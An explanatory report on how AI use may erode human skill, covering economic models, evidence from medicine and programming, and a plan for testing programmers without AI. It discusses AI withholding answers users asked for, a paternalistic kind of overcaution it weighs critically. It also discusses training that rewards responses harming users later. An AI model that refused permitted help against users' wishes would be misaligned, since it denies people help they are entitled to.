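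A firm that needs workers as a fallback for the AI invests in its weakest workers, while a firm competing for staff has more reason to invest in workers already nearly as good as the AI. The firm loses less by involving them in the work, and they gain more from extra skill because pay rises faster at high skill levels. When firms compete for staff, a more capable AI increases training because workers have more to learn from it. A more reliable AI can increase or reduce training.

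Two identical firms can also end up behaving differently. In one example, one firm trains its workers fully and the other not at all. When workers change jobs, the second firm benefits from training it didn't pay for, and earns about 3.6% more per worker than the first.

Training can attract workers only if they can tell which jobs build skill. They may not be able to, since people in the experiments often misjudged how AI had affected their learning. Workers might judge better after months in a job, or by looking at what became of former employees, but a firm that trained people well without advertising it might get little credit. The model also assumes that workers who match or exceed the AI keep their skill however little they practise, so it leaves out experts who lose skill through lack of practice.

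### How fast skill fades

The size and timing of the losses depend on how fast skill fades, and none of these models uses a rate based on data from AI users. At Caosun and Aral's usual rate, someone who stopped practising completely would keep about 74% of their skill after a year and 5% after ten. The accountants' forgetting can't be used to check this rate, because nobody measured how much overall skill they had left.

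The fall in detection among Polish endoscopists offers a rough check on the model. Even if the AI had done all the work in the half of their procedures that used it, the model predicts they would have lost less than 4% of their skill over the three months. Their detection rate without AI fell by 21% of its original value. Detection is not a direct measure of skill, but a gap this large suggests that different patients or changed habits explain much of the fall, or that skill fades far faster than the model assumes. The Norwegian study found no clear loss among experienced endoscopists, which makes fast fading less likely.

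Caosun and Aral write that the decline "is already visible in longitudinal data", citing the cancer study, whose main evidence is staff self-reports. They also cite Barcaui's finding that students who had used ChatGPT to learn retained significantly less after 45 days than students who hadn't. This shows that a gap can last for weeks, but the ChatGPT users may have learned less in the first place. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD synthesis of several studies in which people performed better with AI but had no advantage, and sometimes did worse, once it was gone. Evidence like this better supports the claim that people learn less with AI than the claim that they forget what they knew.

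The assumed link between practice and skill is also doubtful. In Caosun and Aral's model, an accountant who prepares 50 sets of accounts a year instead of 100 eventually becomes half as good. It seems more likely that the first few sets do most to maintain the skill. If so, moderate AI use would reduce skill only slightly, and serious losses would occur only when people almost stopped practising. The model also uses the same rate for learning and forgetting. If people relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it, a firm could repair a loss more cheaply than the model implies.

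Other numbers matter just as much. In the seven-year example, changing γ from 1 to 0.15, a value Caosun and Aral use elsewhere, means handing over more tasks stays worthwhile for longer. The AI then does 83% of the work instead of 12.5%, skill falls to 17% of its potential, and long-run output is about 10% lower instead of 1.6%. Until someone measures these quantities in a real job, no one can tell from the models whether the loss there would be trivial or severe.

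### Whether better AI makes the skill unnecessary

The seven-year example assumes that the AI never improves, which seems unlikely over that long a period. If α rose from 1 to more than 1.25 before output fell below its starting level, the worker would never become less productive than she had been without AI. If α rose above 2.75, the best choice would be to give the AI all the work. She would lose the skill entirely, but output would still be much higher than before.

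However, an AI that improves but still sometimes fails can make matters worse. Aouad and colleagues show this with a model in which an AI either completes a task or fails, and the worker must decide how hard to work before he knows which. Suppose he would give up 30% of the task's value to avoid doing it himself. If the AI works 60% of the time, he does the task himself to be safe, and it always gets done. If the AI works 80% of the time, he relies on it and makes no effort, so the task gets done only 80% of the time and he gets no practice. He is better off because he saves the effort, but his employer may not be.

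An AI that worked 99% of the time would nearly remove this loss, as long as a failure did no more harm than losing the value of one task. In medicine or aviation, one failure can do far more harm, so the skill could be worth maintaining even if people rarely used it. High capability alone would not make the skill unnecessary there, because even a very capable AI can be unavailable or wrong at a critical moment.

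Better AI also affects the skill's value to the worker outside her job. If AI can do the work well everywhere, other employers will pay less for the skill, so losing it costs her less. But if AI is still unreliable and many workers have lost the skill, those who kept it could earn more. Caosun and Aral note that their model leaves out this change in scarcity because it follows one worker at one firm. It also leaves out losses to people outside the firm, such as juniors she might have taught.

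### New skills for old ones

A worker in these models has a single skill, but in practice a programmer who delegates routine code may become less fluent in the language while getting better at designing systems, directing the AI and judging its work. Caosun and Aral accept that such gains could leave workers better off even where their model predicts a loss.

The planning trial by Kewenig and colleagues gives some evidence that people learn to direct AI, but only over a few minutes. Nobody has shown that experience with AI produces new skills that last for years and are worth as much as the old ones.

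Some of the new skills also depend on the old ones. To check an AI's code, for example, a programmer has to be able to find bugs, which is where the AI group in the Trio experiment fell furthest behind. A worker who loses the old skill may therefore lose part of the new one. Knowing how to phrase a request depends less on the old skill, but it may become less valuable as new models get better at understanding vague requests.

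An employer could find out which of these is happening by testing the old skill and the new one separately over several years. If programmers wrote worse code by hand but caught more errors in the AI's code, they would have exchanged one skill for another. If they got worse at both, any rise in output would come from the AI doing more of the work.

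## Economic models of how expertise is passed on

Much of the benefit of learning or teaching can go to people who had no part in the decision, an effect economists call an *externality*. A programmer who spends an afternoon tracing an obscure bug can post the solution on a public forum, where thousands of others may use it. A senior lawyer who trains a junior also helps the people whom that junior will one day train. People tend to ignore these benefits when they decide how much to learn or teach, so a community can lose shared knowledge even if every member acts sensibly.

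The single-worker models describe a tradeoff between a worker's output now and her skill later. Two other models describe what happens to knowledge passed between people when AI weakens their reasons to learn or teach.

### Paying for training with work

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) studies *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people cannot fully write down, such as a banker's sense that a figure in a spreadsheet looks wrong. Beginners pick up tacit knowledge mainly by working beside someone who has it.

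In Ide's model, everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert, so novices would pay a great deal to work for the best. But they have no savings, and banks won't lend against know-how they can neither verify nor repossess, so novices can only offer to work for low wages. Novices work for the best experts for nothing, and there are still too few places for all who want them. Ide interprets a wage of zero loosely, to include the long hours that junior bankers and hospital residents work for their pay.

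When AI takes over novices' routine tasks, they can no longer offer that work in exchange for training. Experts who need less help take on fewer novices, even when the training is worth more to the novice than the AI is to the expert. If novices could borrow against their future earnings, they could pay experts enough to train them anyway.

### Learning from weaker experts

If there are as many novices as experts and each working expert needs 1.7 novices, only the top 59% of experts can find enough novices to work, so the next generation learns only from them. In one of Ide's examples, automation reduces the need to 1.2 novices per expert. Every novice still has a job, but now the top 83% of experts teach. Some novices learn from weaker experts than before and later pass on that weaker skill.

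The economy grows because the best experts each pass their skill to more than one person:

growth factor per period = (novices per expert)^θ

θ (theta) is between 0 and 1, and it is higher when exceptional experts are less rare. With θ at 0.5, as in the example, output grows by about 30% per period before the automation and 10% after it. Output first jumps by 68%, because the machines are twice as productive as novices and more experts can work. After three periods it is back level with where it would have been without the automation, and after four it is 16% lower. The example's discount rate suggests that a period lasts about ten years.

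Ide proves that the automation reduces welfare if people give enough weight to future income. In the example, a small change in the discount rate reverses the result. Ignoring the cost of the machines, total discounted income falls by about a sixth at a discount rate of 4% a year but rises by about 7% at 5%.

Growth falls only if automation reduces the number of novices who work with the best experts. A lawyer who needed four juniors on a case might now need three. If she still handles one case at a time, she trains fewer people, but if the machine frees enough of her time to handle two, she trains six. Ide finds that growth falls when the machine is barely better than a novice, because it then saves the expert little time, and when the tasks that novices still do take up most of the expert's attention. Automating work that teaches nothing does not slow growth, and technology that creates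 new tasks for novices speeds it up.

Where a particular tool weakens training, Ide suggests taxing or limiting it, subsidising junior jobs with good mentors, or publicly funding apprenticeships and residencies. Counting junior jobs alone would not reveal the problem, because nobody in the example loses one.

Ide cites two studies, neither involving AI, that offer some evidence that early colleagues matter this much. Emanuel and colleagues studied a large American firm and found that younger engineers received more feedback when they shared an office with experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. Oyer found that economists who entered a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive in research for years afterwards.

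The model's most doubtful assumption is that novices can get tacit knowledge only from a person. The customer-support tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied seems to have taught new agents some of it. If other tools can do this, AI could spread best practices even while reducing the number of places for novices with the best mentors. Ide raises this possibility but leaves it out of the model.

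### Private answers and shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, working paper, February 2026) considers knowledge that a whole community can use. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor needs both, and the model assumes that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

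Effort produces both kinds at once. A programmer who tracks down a bug repairs her own system and also learns something that others could use. She gets paid for the repair. Her contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect her, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes, so the community needs a constant supply of it.

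In the model, AI gives people advice about their particular case, which replaces some of their effort. General knowledge instead makes effort more worthwhile. For example, examining a patient is more useful to a doctor who understands the disease. Better AI advice therefore reduces effort, which reduces general knowledge, which gives people even less reason to make an effort.

The stock of general knowledge measures how precisely people can estimate the facts that everyone needs. It changes from one period to the next like this:

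1 / next stock = 1 / (current stock + new contributions) + speed of change in the world

If the stock of knowledge and the contributions to it are both 1 and the speed of change is 0.5, the stock stays at 1. If AI advice halves the contributions, the next stock is 0.86. The stock would eventually settle at 0.78 if contributions stayed at that lower level, but they fall further because effort is now less rewarding.

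### When the decline feeds itself

Whether the decline stops depends on the *elasticity* of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a collapse of general knowledge can sustain itself if this elasticity is above 4.

The number comes from what happens when little knowledge is left. Suppose an already small stock of knowledge shrinks to a tenth of its size. A smaller stock loses less as the world changes, so the contributions needed to maintain it fall to a hundredth of their previous level. With an elasticity of 2, actual contributions fall only to a tenth, which is more than enough for the stock to recover. With an elasticity of 6, they fall to a thousandth, and the stock keeps shrinking towards zero.

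Above 4, a community with moderately accurate AI keeps a large stock of general knowledge if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the amount the community needs to start with, and beyond a certain accuracy, its general knowledge collapses however much it starts with. Below 4, this collapse does not occur, but more accurate AI still leaves the community with less general knowledge.

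An elasticity of 4 means that a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third, which is a strong response. The paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate the elasticity for any real group. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to be lower in professions like medicine, where long compulsory training guarantees a minimum of learning. The case for a gradual loss is stronger than the case for a collapse because it does not depend on such a strong response.

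### Why the best accuracy may be in the middle

An invented example shows how more accurate advice can lead to worse decisions in the long run. In it, a decision succeeds only if the person gets both the general facts and the specifics right, and errors in the two are independent.

| | General facts right | Specifics right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 95% | 68% | 65% |
| Moderately accurate AI | 90% | 90% | 81% |
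| Very accurate AI | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Moving from weak to moderate AI greatly improves the specifics and reduces general knowledge only slightly. Moving from moderate to strong AI can improve the specifics only a little, because they are already mostly right, but it discourages the effort that maintains general knowledge. Under a technical condition, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to some level and then falls. For some parameter values that level is zero, so any AI advice on the specifics does harm in the long run.

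They suggest that a regulator could add random noise to the AI's advice to keep its accuracy at the best level. If general knowledge has already run low, the regulator would first block the advice, so that people have to work things out themselves, and then allow it up to a permanent cap. The right cap would be hard to set. In very large communities with an elasticity above 4, the formulas put the best accuracy at more than 80% of the level that causes a complete collapse, so a regulator who slightly misjudged either level could cause the collapse the cap was meant to prevent.

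A cap would also make decisions worse now. For example, patients today would get less accurate recommendations so that future doctors understand disease better. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an endless future, so the harm from a temporary ban does not affect their assessment, even if the ban lasts for decades. Someone who gives more weight to people alive now could reasonably reject the policy.

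In the model, better ways of sharing what people learn always raise welfare and make collapse less likely, without making the advice worse. A designer could also change how people get the advice, as Bastani and colleagues did with the maths tutor that asked students for their own attempt. The model doesn't include this option, because its AI only gives a recommendation.

### What the collapse model leaves out

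Each person in this model lives for a single period, so generations don't overlap. Nobody learns for the sake of their own later career, and no experienced worker teaches a beginner. In practice, a doctor with thirty years of work ahead has a reason to understand a disease even if the AI's advice is enough to treat today's patient. If people in the model lived longer, their effort to learn would probably fall less, but most of the benefit of general knowledge would still go to others.

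The model also treats effort purely as a burden, although some people enjoy working things out. If a few of them kept contributing however good the AI became, general knowledge could not fall to zero. It could still fall a long way, because everyone else would contribute less.

Acemoglu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about *synthetic data*, which AI generates without human effort. They accept that it can add real knowledge where a computer can check the result, as in board games or formal mathematical proofs. Where checking is slow or there is no clear right answer, they expect AI's output to become self-referential. When they add a steady flow of useful synthetic data to the model, knowledge no longer collapses completely. In the worst outcome a small stock remains, though more accurate advice still reduces it.

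This result assumes that the flow of synthetic data stays fixed while the advice improves. But the same progress could make AI better at both advising people and discovering things, and if the discoveries grew fast enough, general knowledge would rise. Another reason to doubt the result is that chatbots already explain general facts as well as give personal advice. In another extension, AI also helps pool what people learn, and the main results hold only if this pooling doesn't improve too quickly.

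### The decline of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites press reports that the site received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The December 2025 figure was 78% lower than a year earlier.

The fall began years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as search engines and software documentation improved, and accelerated after it, so AI did not cause all of it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that links part of the fall to chatbots, and a study that found people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Comparing areas is more informative than a falling total, because a general loss of interest in Wikipedia should affect other areas too.

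This is good evidence for the first step of the model, in which people turn to private advice and contribute less in public. It is much weaker evidence that general knowledge is shrinking. Some of the missing questions would have repeated old ones. AI companies may also keep the questions people now ask chatbots and train later models on them, which would preserve some of the knowledge privately. Researchers could test the next step by measuring whether programmers now take longer to solve problems too new for any AI model to have learned about, such as faults in recently released software.

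### Fewer jobs for beginners

In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated a study of American payroll records. According to Catrinescu's summary, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs, compared with 15% a year earlier. The 19% is the gap between the two groups, not the share of jobs that disappeared. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by 11% in the more exposed jobs and rose by 10% in the less exposed ones. If both started at 100, they ended at 89 and 110, and 89 is about 19% less than 110.

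Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, so a general decline in those occupations is an unlikely explanation. The fall was also concentrated in jobs where AI automates work instead of assisting people with it. Ide cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment held steady. But Ide also lists studies with different results, including one that found gains for younger workers and a Danish one that found little effect on earnings.

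Remote work is another possible explanation, since many jobs that AI can do are also easy to do from home, and employers may avoid hiring beginners because they are hard to train remotely. The research on engineers who shared an office makes this plausible. But remote work spread in 2020, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap was still widening in 2026, unless employers were slow to react. The starting date may also exaggerate the fall, since employment of young software developers peaked in late 2022.

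The European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area mainly to a cooling economy and considers the evidence too thin to blame either AI or remote work. The OECD also thinks language models have played a limited role. Both studied young people in general, so their conclusions are compatible with a real effect in a few American occupations.

A fall in junior jobs does not by itself show that expertise is being lost. The young people affected may learn a different trade, or the same one at another firm, and the jobs that disappeared may have taught them little. The experts of 2026 are still working, so a shortage would take years to appear. But in Ide's model, expertise can decline even when no jobs are lost. Researchers could get better evidence by tracking which firms and mentors young workers end up with, then testing several years later what they can do without AI.

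### How long it takes to replace experts

Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model from one worker to a firm with junior and senior staff. Juniors do the work that AI handles well, and seniors do the work that needs judgement. Skill grows with unaided practice as in the original model, which gives the time a junior needs to become a senior:

years to become a senior = ln[(1 − current skill) / (1 − senior skill)] / 0.2

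In the model, senior skill is 0.9 of full potential. The average junior in 2022 has a skill of 0.73 and needs about 5 years of practice to reach that level. In the main scenario, juniors rely on AI so much that their average skill falls to 0.39 by 2035, and they would then need about 9 years. The time needed ranges from about 8 to 11 years across the scenarios priced in the paper.

That is the time it takes to train one senior. Rebuilding a whole pool takes longer, because seniors also retire. In the main scenario, a firm with ten seniors in 2022 has 6.8 in 2035 and is training new ones at 36% of the 2022 rate. If it returned to the 2022 rate at once, it would add half a senior a year (5% of the original ten), while 5% of its remaining seniors retired each year. It would then take about 14 years to recover half of the lost seniors. But the firm would need only about 7.2 seniors by 2035, and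 it could reach that number in less than three years. Both calculations leave out the delay before the first new seniors finish their training.

These numbers are meant to illustrate how the timing depends on the assumptions and are not forecasts. Catrinescu chose the threshold for senior skill, the retirement rate and several other important values without data. At the faster learning rate that Caosun and Aral usually assume, 9 years would become 6. Catrinescu also assumes that juniors learn nothing from work they do with AI, which is hard to reconcile with the customer-support results. Catrinescu acknowledges that this is a modelling choice and that juniors might learn by dealing with the consequences of the AI's mistakes.

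In the model, a firm can keep training going by giving juniors a fifth of the work that AI can't yet do and having them do it unaided. It then trains new seniors at 59% of the 2022 rate instead of 36%, which is enough to keep the number of seniors within about 2% of what it needs. The firm loses about 4% of its output in 2035 because juniors do this work less well. The saving from using AI is still several times larger, but a manager focused on the short term has little reason to accept the loss. Some firms may accept it anyway. Catrinescu reports that IBM planned to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to make sure that it would have senior staff later.

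## What tests of a model's values leave out

In the economic models, workers can lose skill by using an AI that does its job well and never misleads anyone. A developer who tested that AI before release might find nothing wrong, because such tests mostly use the AI's answers to judge whether it tells the truth, refuses dangerous requests and treats groups of people fairly. But the effect on a worker's skill depends on what she does with the answers and what she would have done without them.

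### The same answer for different people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, that testing a model alone can settle few questions about safety. With some exceptions, they say, a safety question is not properly posed unless it specifies where and how people use the model.

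Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model doesn't have access to, so a developer could stop it from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, in this case in email scanners and lists of dangerous sites. They extend the argument to cheating, because a model has no way to determine whether a task is someone's homework.

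The argument also applies to people who aren't misusing anything. Suppose two people ask for a spreadsheet formula that finds duplicate names. One runs a bakery and needs it once. The other is a new data analyst who will soon have to write formulas in front of clients. A correct formula with no explanation is honest, harmless and accurate in both cases. It saves the baker half an hour but deprives the analyst of some practice she needed. A test that scores the answer would give it the same mark both times.

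The comparison with phishing is imperfect. A criminal will lie about what an email is for, but the analyst has no reason to hide that she wants to learn, so a model could find out by asking her. A pupil with graded homework has a reason to lie, so the model can do more for people who want to learn than for people whose teachers want them to learn.

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor are less sweeping than their title suggests. They see some use in training and testing models for safety, and they want models to refuse some requests, such as those for child sexual abuse material, in any context.

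### Assessing the organisation too

Traditional safety engineers assess products in their context of use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, which engineers assess for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Safety work on large language models typically looks at risks that don't depend on one application, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. To assess a coding assistant the way engineers assess self-driving cars, evaluators would have to specify its users and conditions, for example first-year trainees with a deadline every Friday.

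Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, proposes assessing the organisation that deploys the AI as well as the AI itself. An assessor would ask what the organisation is trying to maximise, whether it has the expertise and safeguards to manage the risks, who is accountable, and whether anyone is watching for unforeseen effects. Terren criticises the European Union's AI Act for largely leaving out this kind of assessment. Under the Act, a multinational with lawyers and audit procedures falls into the same risk class as a small recruitment platform with little capacity for oversight, if both use AI for the same purpose.

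Incentives are especially useful to examine because an assessor can do so before anyone has lost any skill. In Caosun and Aral's model, a manager who expects to leave after three years hands more work to the AI than the worker would choose to. An assessor could look for the same problem in a real firm's bonus scheme and staff turnover. Finding it would be a reason to expect a loss of skill, but only a withdrawal test could show whether one had occurred.

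Terren's article is a short opinion piece and gives no method for scoring incentives. One of its examples also counts against its argument. A hiring tool had learned from biased past decisions to mark down candidates from women's colleges. Terren presents the bias as a failure of deployment, but a tester could have found it in the model by submitting pairs of CVs that differed only in the college.

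### Ten papers in 18,000

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, May 2026) reports how much attention AI researchers give to different risks, based on a keyword search of the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only 10 concerned risks to people's thinking or mental health, and none was about deskilling.

The search probably missed some relevant work. The published keywords for deskilling are "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", and a paper can study the subject without using any of them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, for instance, has none in its title. The researchers also had too many papers to check the results by hand. The conferences they searched mainly publish technical work on AI systems, while many studies of skill appear in medical or economics journals, or at conferences on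 how people use computers.

Chalkidis and Søgaard say they were looking for general trends, not exact numbers. The trend would hold even if they had missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, because the true figure would then be only 100 in 18,000, or about 0.6%.

However, their case that deskilling is a serious risk is weaker than their case that researchers neglect it. They rely partly on the brain recordings from the ChatGPT essay study. They also describe the Polish colonoscopy study as randomised, although the reported fall in detection comes from comparing two periods.

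They suggest five reasons for the neglect:

- Developers give priority to risks that the law covers, such as discrimination and illegal content.
- Developers favour safety work that makes their products more attractive. People want a chatbot that is accurate and polite, but a chatbot that encouraged them to use it less would cost its developer money.
- Some harms are easy to identify. A reviewer can spot an offensive sentence in a single answer, while a loss of skill develops gradually over many conversations.
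- Researchers and companies prefer problems on which they can make quick progress, often because good test data already exist.
- Academic research follows the AI industry, which has more money, computing power and staff.

Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that the list relies heavily on their own perception. The most convincing reason is probably that the harm is hard to identify, since the experiments on skill could detect it only by taking the AI away. The influence of industry is less convincing, because researchers at AI companies have produced some of the main studies of skill, including the Trio experiment and the planning trial. Commercial incentives are a plausible obstacle, but they are mixed, since OpenAI's study mode suggests that developers see some demand for a chatbot that holds back answers.

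### Dependence in developers' documents

Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched technical reports and *system cards*, documents in which developers describe a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. They covered seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, released from 2022 to December 2025, and this time checked by hand that the keywords had the relevant meaning. Developers discussed toxicity and fairness from the start, and increasingly discussed cyberattacks and weapons, but wrote little about deskilling or addiction. The search did not include system cards from 2026, which may cover these two risks more fully.

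Some developers also publish a specification of how they want their models to behave, such as the Model Spec described in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). At least one specification, *Claude's Constitution*, addresses dependence directly. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and uses it in training. The company asks Claude not to encourage excessive reliance on itself if this isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. If the person has said they want to get better at the task, Anthropic wants Claude to take that into account.

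This is a reasonable standard, but Anthropic warns that Claude may not always meet it. A tester could write conversations in which a user mentions an upcoming exam, then check whether Claude offers a different kind of help. That would still test only the model's values, because it wouldn't measure whether anyone learned more.

The standard also depends on people knowing what relying on AI does to them. The students in Turkey who didn't notice that the ordinary chatbot had reduced their learning might well have endorsed how they used it, even on reflection.

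### How ratings could favour full answers

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly by Google researchers, puts more emphasis on the model. It argues that developers train models on what people prefer in the moment, which can reward behaviour that harms those people later.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common training method, people compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A standard formula links the scores to people's choices:

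chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose a student asks about an equation, and raters compare two responses, a full solution and a hint. If 70% of raters choose the solution, it scores about 0.85 points higher. A chatbot trained only to maximize this score would always give the solution, even though 30% of raters preferred the hint. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, so the shift would be less extreme. The student's exam comes days after the rating, so her result can't affect the score.

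The planning trial by Kewenig and colleagues gives some support to this argument. People who had to plan first wrote better briefs but rated the AI as less helpful, so training on those ratings would have favoured the ordinary chat window.

An experiment by Sharma and colleagues gives more mixed evidence. They wrote 360 artificial prompts inviting an AI to take over a person's judgement or decision, generated up to 32 responses to each, and selected the one a reward model scored highest. The share of selected responses that took over barely changed as the number of responses to choose from grew. It would have risen if the reward model tended to score such responses higher. This suggests that the reward model neither strongly encouraged the behaviour nor corrected it. The prompts were about personal judgements, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward model would score a full solution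 higher than a hint.

### Training for long-term benefit

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online, show how hard it is to find a better target. Denton and colleagues describe how developers first trained these systems to maximise clicks and later turned to long-term measures, mostly of how much people kept using the service. Continued use would be a poor target for skill, because someone who never learns to do a task has more reason to keep asking for help.

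A more suitable target would include how well people do without the AI several weeks later. In a simple version, the developer would train the model to maximise

rating score + *w* × later gain in unaided skill

where *w* is the value placed on skill. In the example above, the hint would win if *w* times its extra benefit to the student's skill exceeded 0.85. Somebody would have to choose *w*, and a student and a baker might want very different values. Denton and colleagues say that developers must make explicit whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and according to which values.

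The data would also be expensive to collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, a developer would need about 400 people in each group to take a test without AI, whereas a rating takes one click. Denton and colleagues add that a later outcome is hard to trace to one feature of a model because much else happens in people's lives. Developers could solve this by randomly assigning people to different versions of the model, but they might have replaced it by the time the results arrived.

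A cheaper approach would be to use a few long trials to find out which behaviours help people learn, then reward those behaviours in training. For instance, a developer might reward a model for asking to see a student's attempt. But a behaviour that helps in one subject may not help in another.

### What a well-disposed model can change

Denton and colleagues accept that training is only one of many places to intervene. The best reason to intervene in training is that many people have nobody else to choose a suitable setting for them. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a report that, by mid-2025, about 70% of ChatGPT use was unrelated to work. Someone teaching herself Spanish at home may have no teacher or employer to set up an AI tutor for her, so the developer's defaults make up much of her deployment context.

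Even a well-designed setting depends on how the model behaves. A tutor like the one that prevented a loss of learning in the Turkish trial works only if the model keeps following its instructions when a student begs for the answer.

A model with good values could ask whether someone wants to learn or just to finish the task, and offer a hint before a solution. Chalkidis and Søgaard tried something similar by instructing the model DeepSeek V3.2 to protect the user's cognitive abilities as well as fulfil requests. In a demonstration with three examples, about a recipe, a film and some code for a chart, it asked questions instead of giving a long answer straight away. They did not test whether this helped anyone learn. Some of these questions may improve the answer without teaching the user much, such as asking what is in the fridge before suggesting a recipe.

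No model can give people more time or change what they are rewarded for. A hint would have been little use to the sales representative in Lee and colleagues' survey who feared losing their job over a daily quota. A model also can't stop a school from giving marks for copied homework, or get a hospital to hire enough staff to plan some treatments by hand. An employer may also be able to override a model's good behaviour. Anthropic lets companies that build products on Claude change or restrict its defaults within limits, so a firm that wanted fast results could probably tell Claude to skip the hints.

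Chalkidis and Søgaard see no clear financial incentive for developers to make AI more demanding to use, so they call for public information campaigns and regulation. A developer that gave hints on its own might lose customers to a rival that gave full answers. A rule requiring every developer to give hints would remove that disadvantage, but it would also impose hints on the baker.

### People who only want the answer

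A model that guesses who wants to learn will sometimes guess wrong. Suppose 20 out of 100 people who ask for a formula want to learn how to write it. If the model recognises 70% of them and mistakes 10% of the others for learners, it will offer hints to 14 learners and to 8 people who only want the formula. More than a third of the hints would go to the wrong people, and 6 learners would get no hint. Instead of guessing, the model could ask once and remember the reply, since users would soon tire of being asked every time. It could also give the answer and offer to explain it.

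Holding back an answer is *paternalism* if the model does it against someone's wishes, for their own good. Anthropic warns against this and wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. Sharma and colleagues note that people's high ratings for conversations in which they hand over judgement may reflect a lasting desire to defer, not just a short-term preference. If so, training models to resist this deference would go against what many people want even in the long run.

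Paternalism is even harder to defend when its benefits are uncertain. Participants in the cover letter experiments learned from seeing a finished example, so an AI that insisted on giving them hints instead could have annoyed them and taught them less.

The hardest cases involve a person who wants different things at different times. A student might ask a chatbot on Monday not to give her any solutions before Friday's exam, then ask for one on Thursday night. If the model refused, it would be following her own rule rather than imposing the developer's idea of what is good for her. But she may have a good reason to change her mind, such as having already tried the problem for an hour. The model could remind her of the rule and let her decide, although this would do little to protect her if she was asking only because she was tired.

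The objection to paternalism applies more strongly to a developer than to a school. Pupils know that a school sets exercises for practice, and a teacher can see who is stuck and make an exception. A developer that forced everyone to accept hints would be deciding for millions of strangers without knowing why they had asked. It makes more sense for developers to make hints easy to choose and for teachers to decide when to require them.

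## How to assess a deployment's effect on skill

An organisation that wants to know what its people will be able to do without an AI model has to test them, because tests of the model's answers don't measure this. Suppose a software firm makes the booking system for a group of hospitals. It has 60 programmers, 20 of them juniors, and plans to give them a coding agent. The firm wants to know whether the programmers will lose, or never develop, skills that the hospitals depend on.

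### Choosing the skills

The firm lists what its programmers do and asks, for each skill, when somebody would need it without the agent. It keeps three.

| Skill | Why it must survive | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a failure to its cause | The booking system may go down when the agent is unavailable, or because of something the agent did | Repair a broken copy of the system |
| Judging a proposed change | Programmers have to review the agent's work every day | Review 20 changes, half of them with planted errors |
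| Knowing how the parts of the system fit together | Programmers need this for both of the other skills | Predict what a given change would break |

It leaves out a fourth skill, remembering a programming library's exact commands, because programmers can look those up even when the agent is down. It also asks the programmers which skills they would be sorry to lose.

The skills need separate scores because they may fade at different rates. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised, but they had become worse at mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. If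 programmers are similar, they might keep writing code fluently after losing their understanding of how the system works, and averaging the three test scores could hide this.

### Testing before launch

Everyone takes the tests before the firm deploys the agent. The firm prepares several versions and varies the order in which people take them, so that a harder version doesn't look like a loss of skill. The markers don't know who will get the agent.

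The tests should include something unexpected. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance for airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration, cautions that pilots know many standard hand-flown exercises so well that these may not measure their real skill. It suggests adding surprises, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual guidance systems. The firm could likewise break a part of the booking system that nobody has been told to study.

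It then draws lots to decide who gets the agent first, separately for juniors and seniors so that each group of 30 has ten juniors. If volunteers went first, the keenest programmers would probably all be in one group.

| | Early group | Late group |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Tests without AI | Tests without AI |
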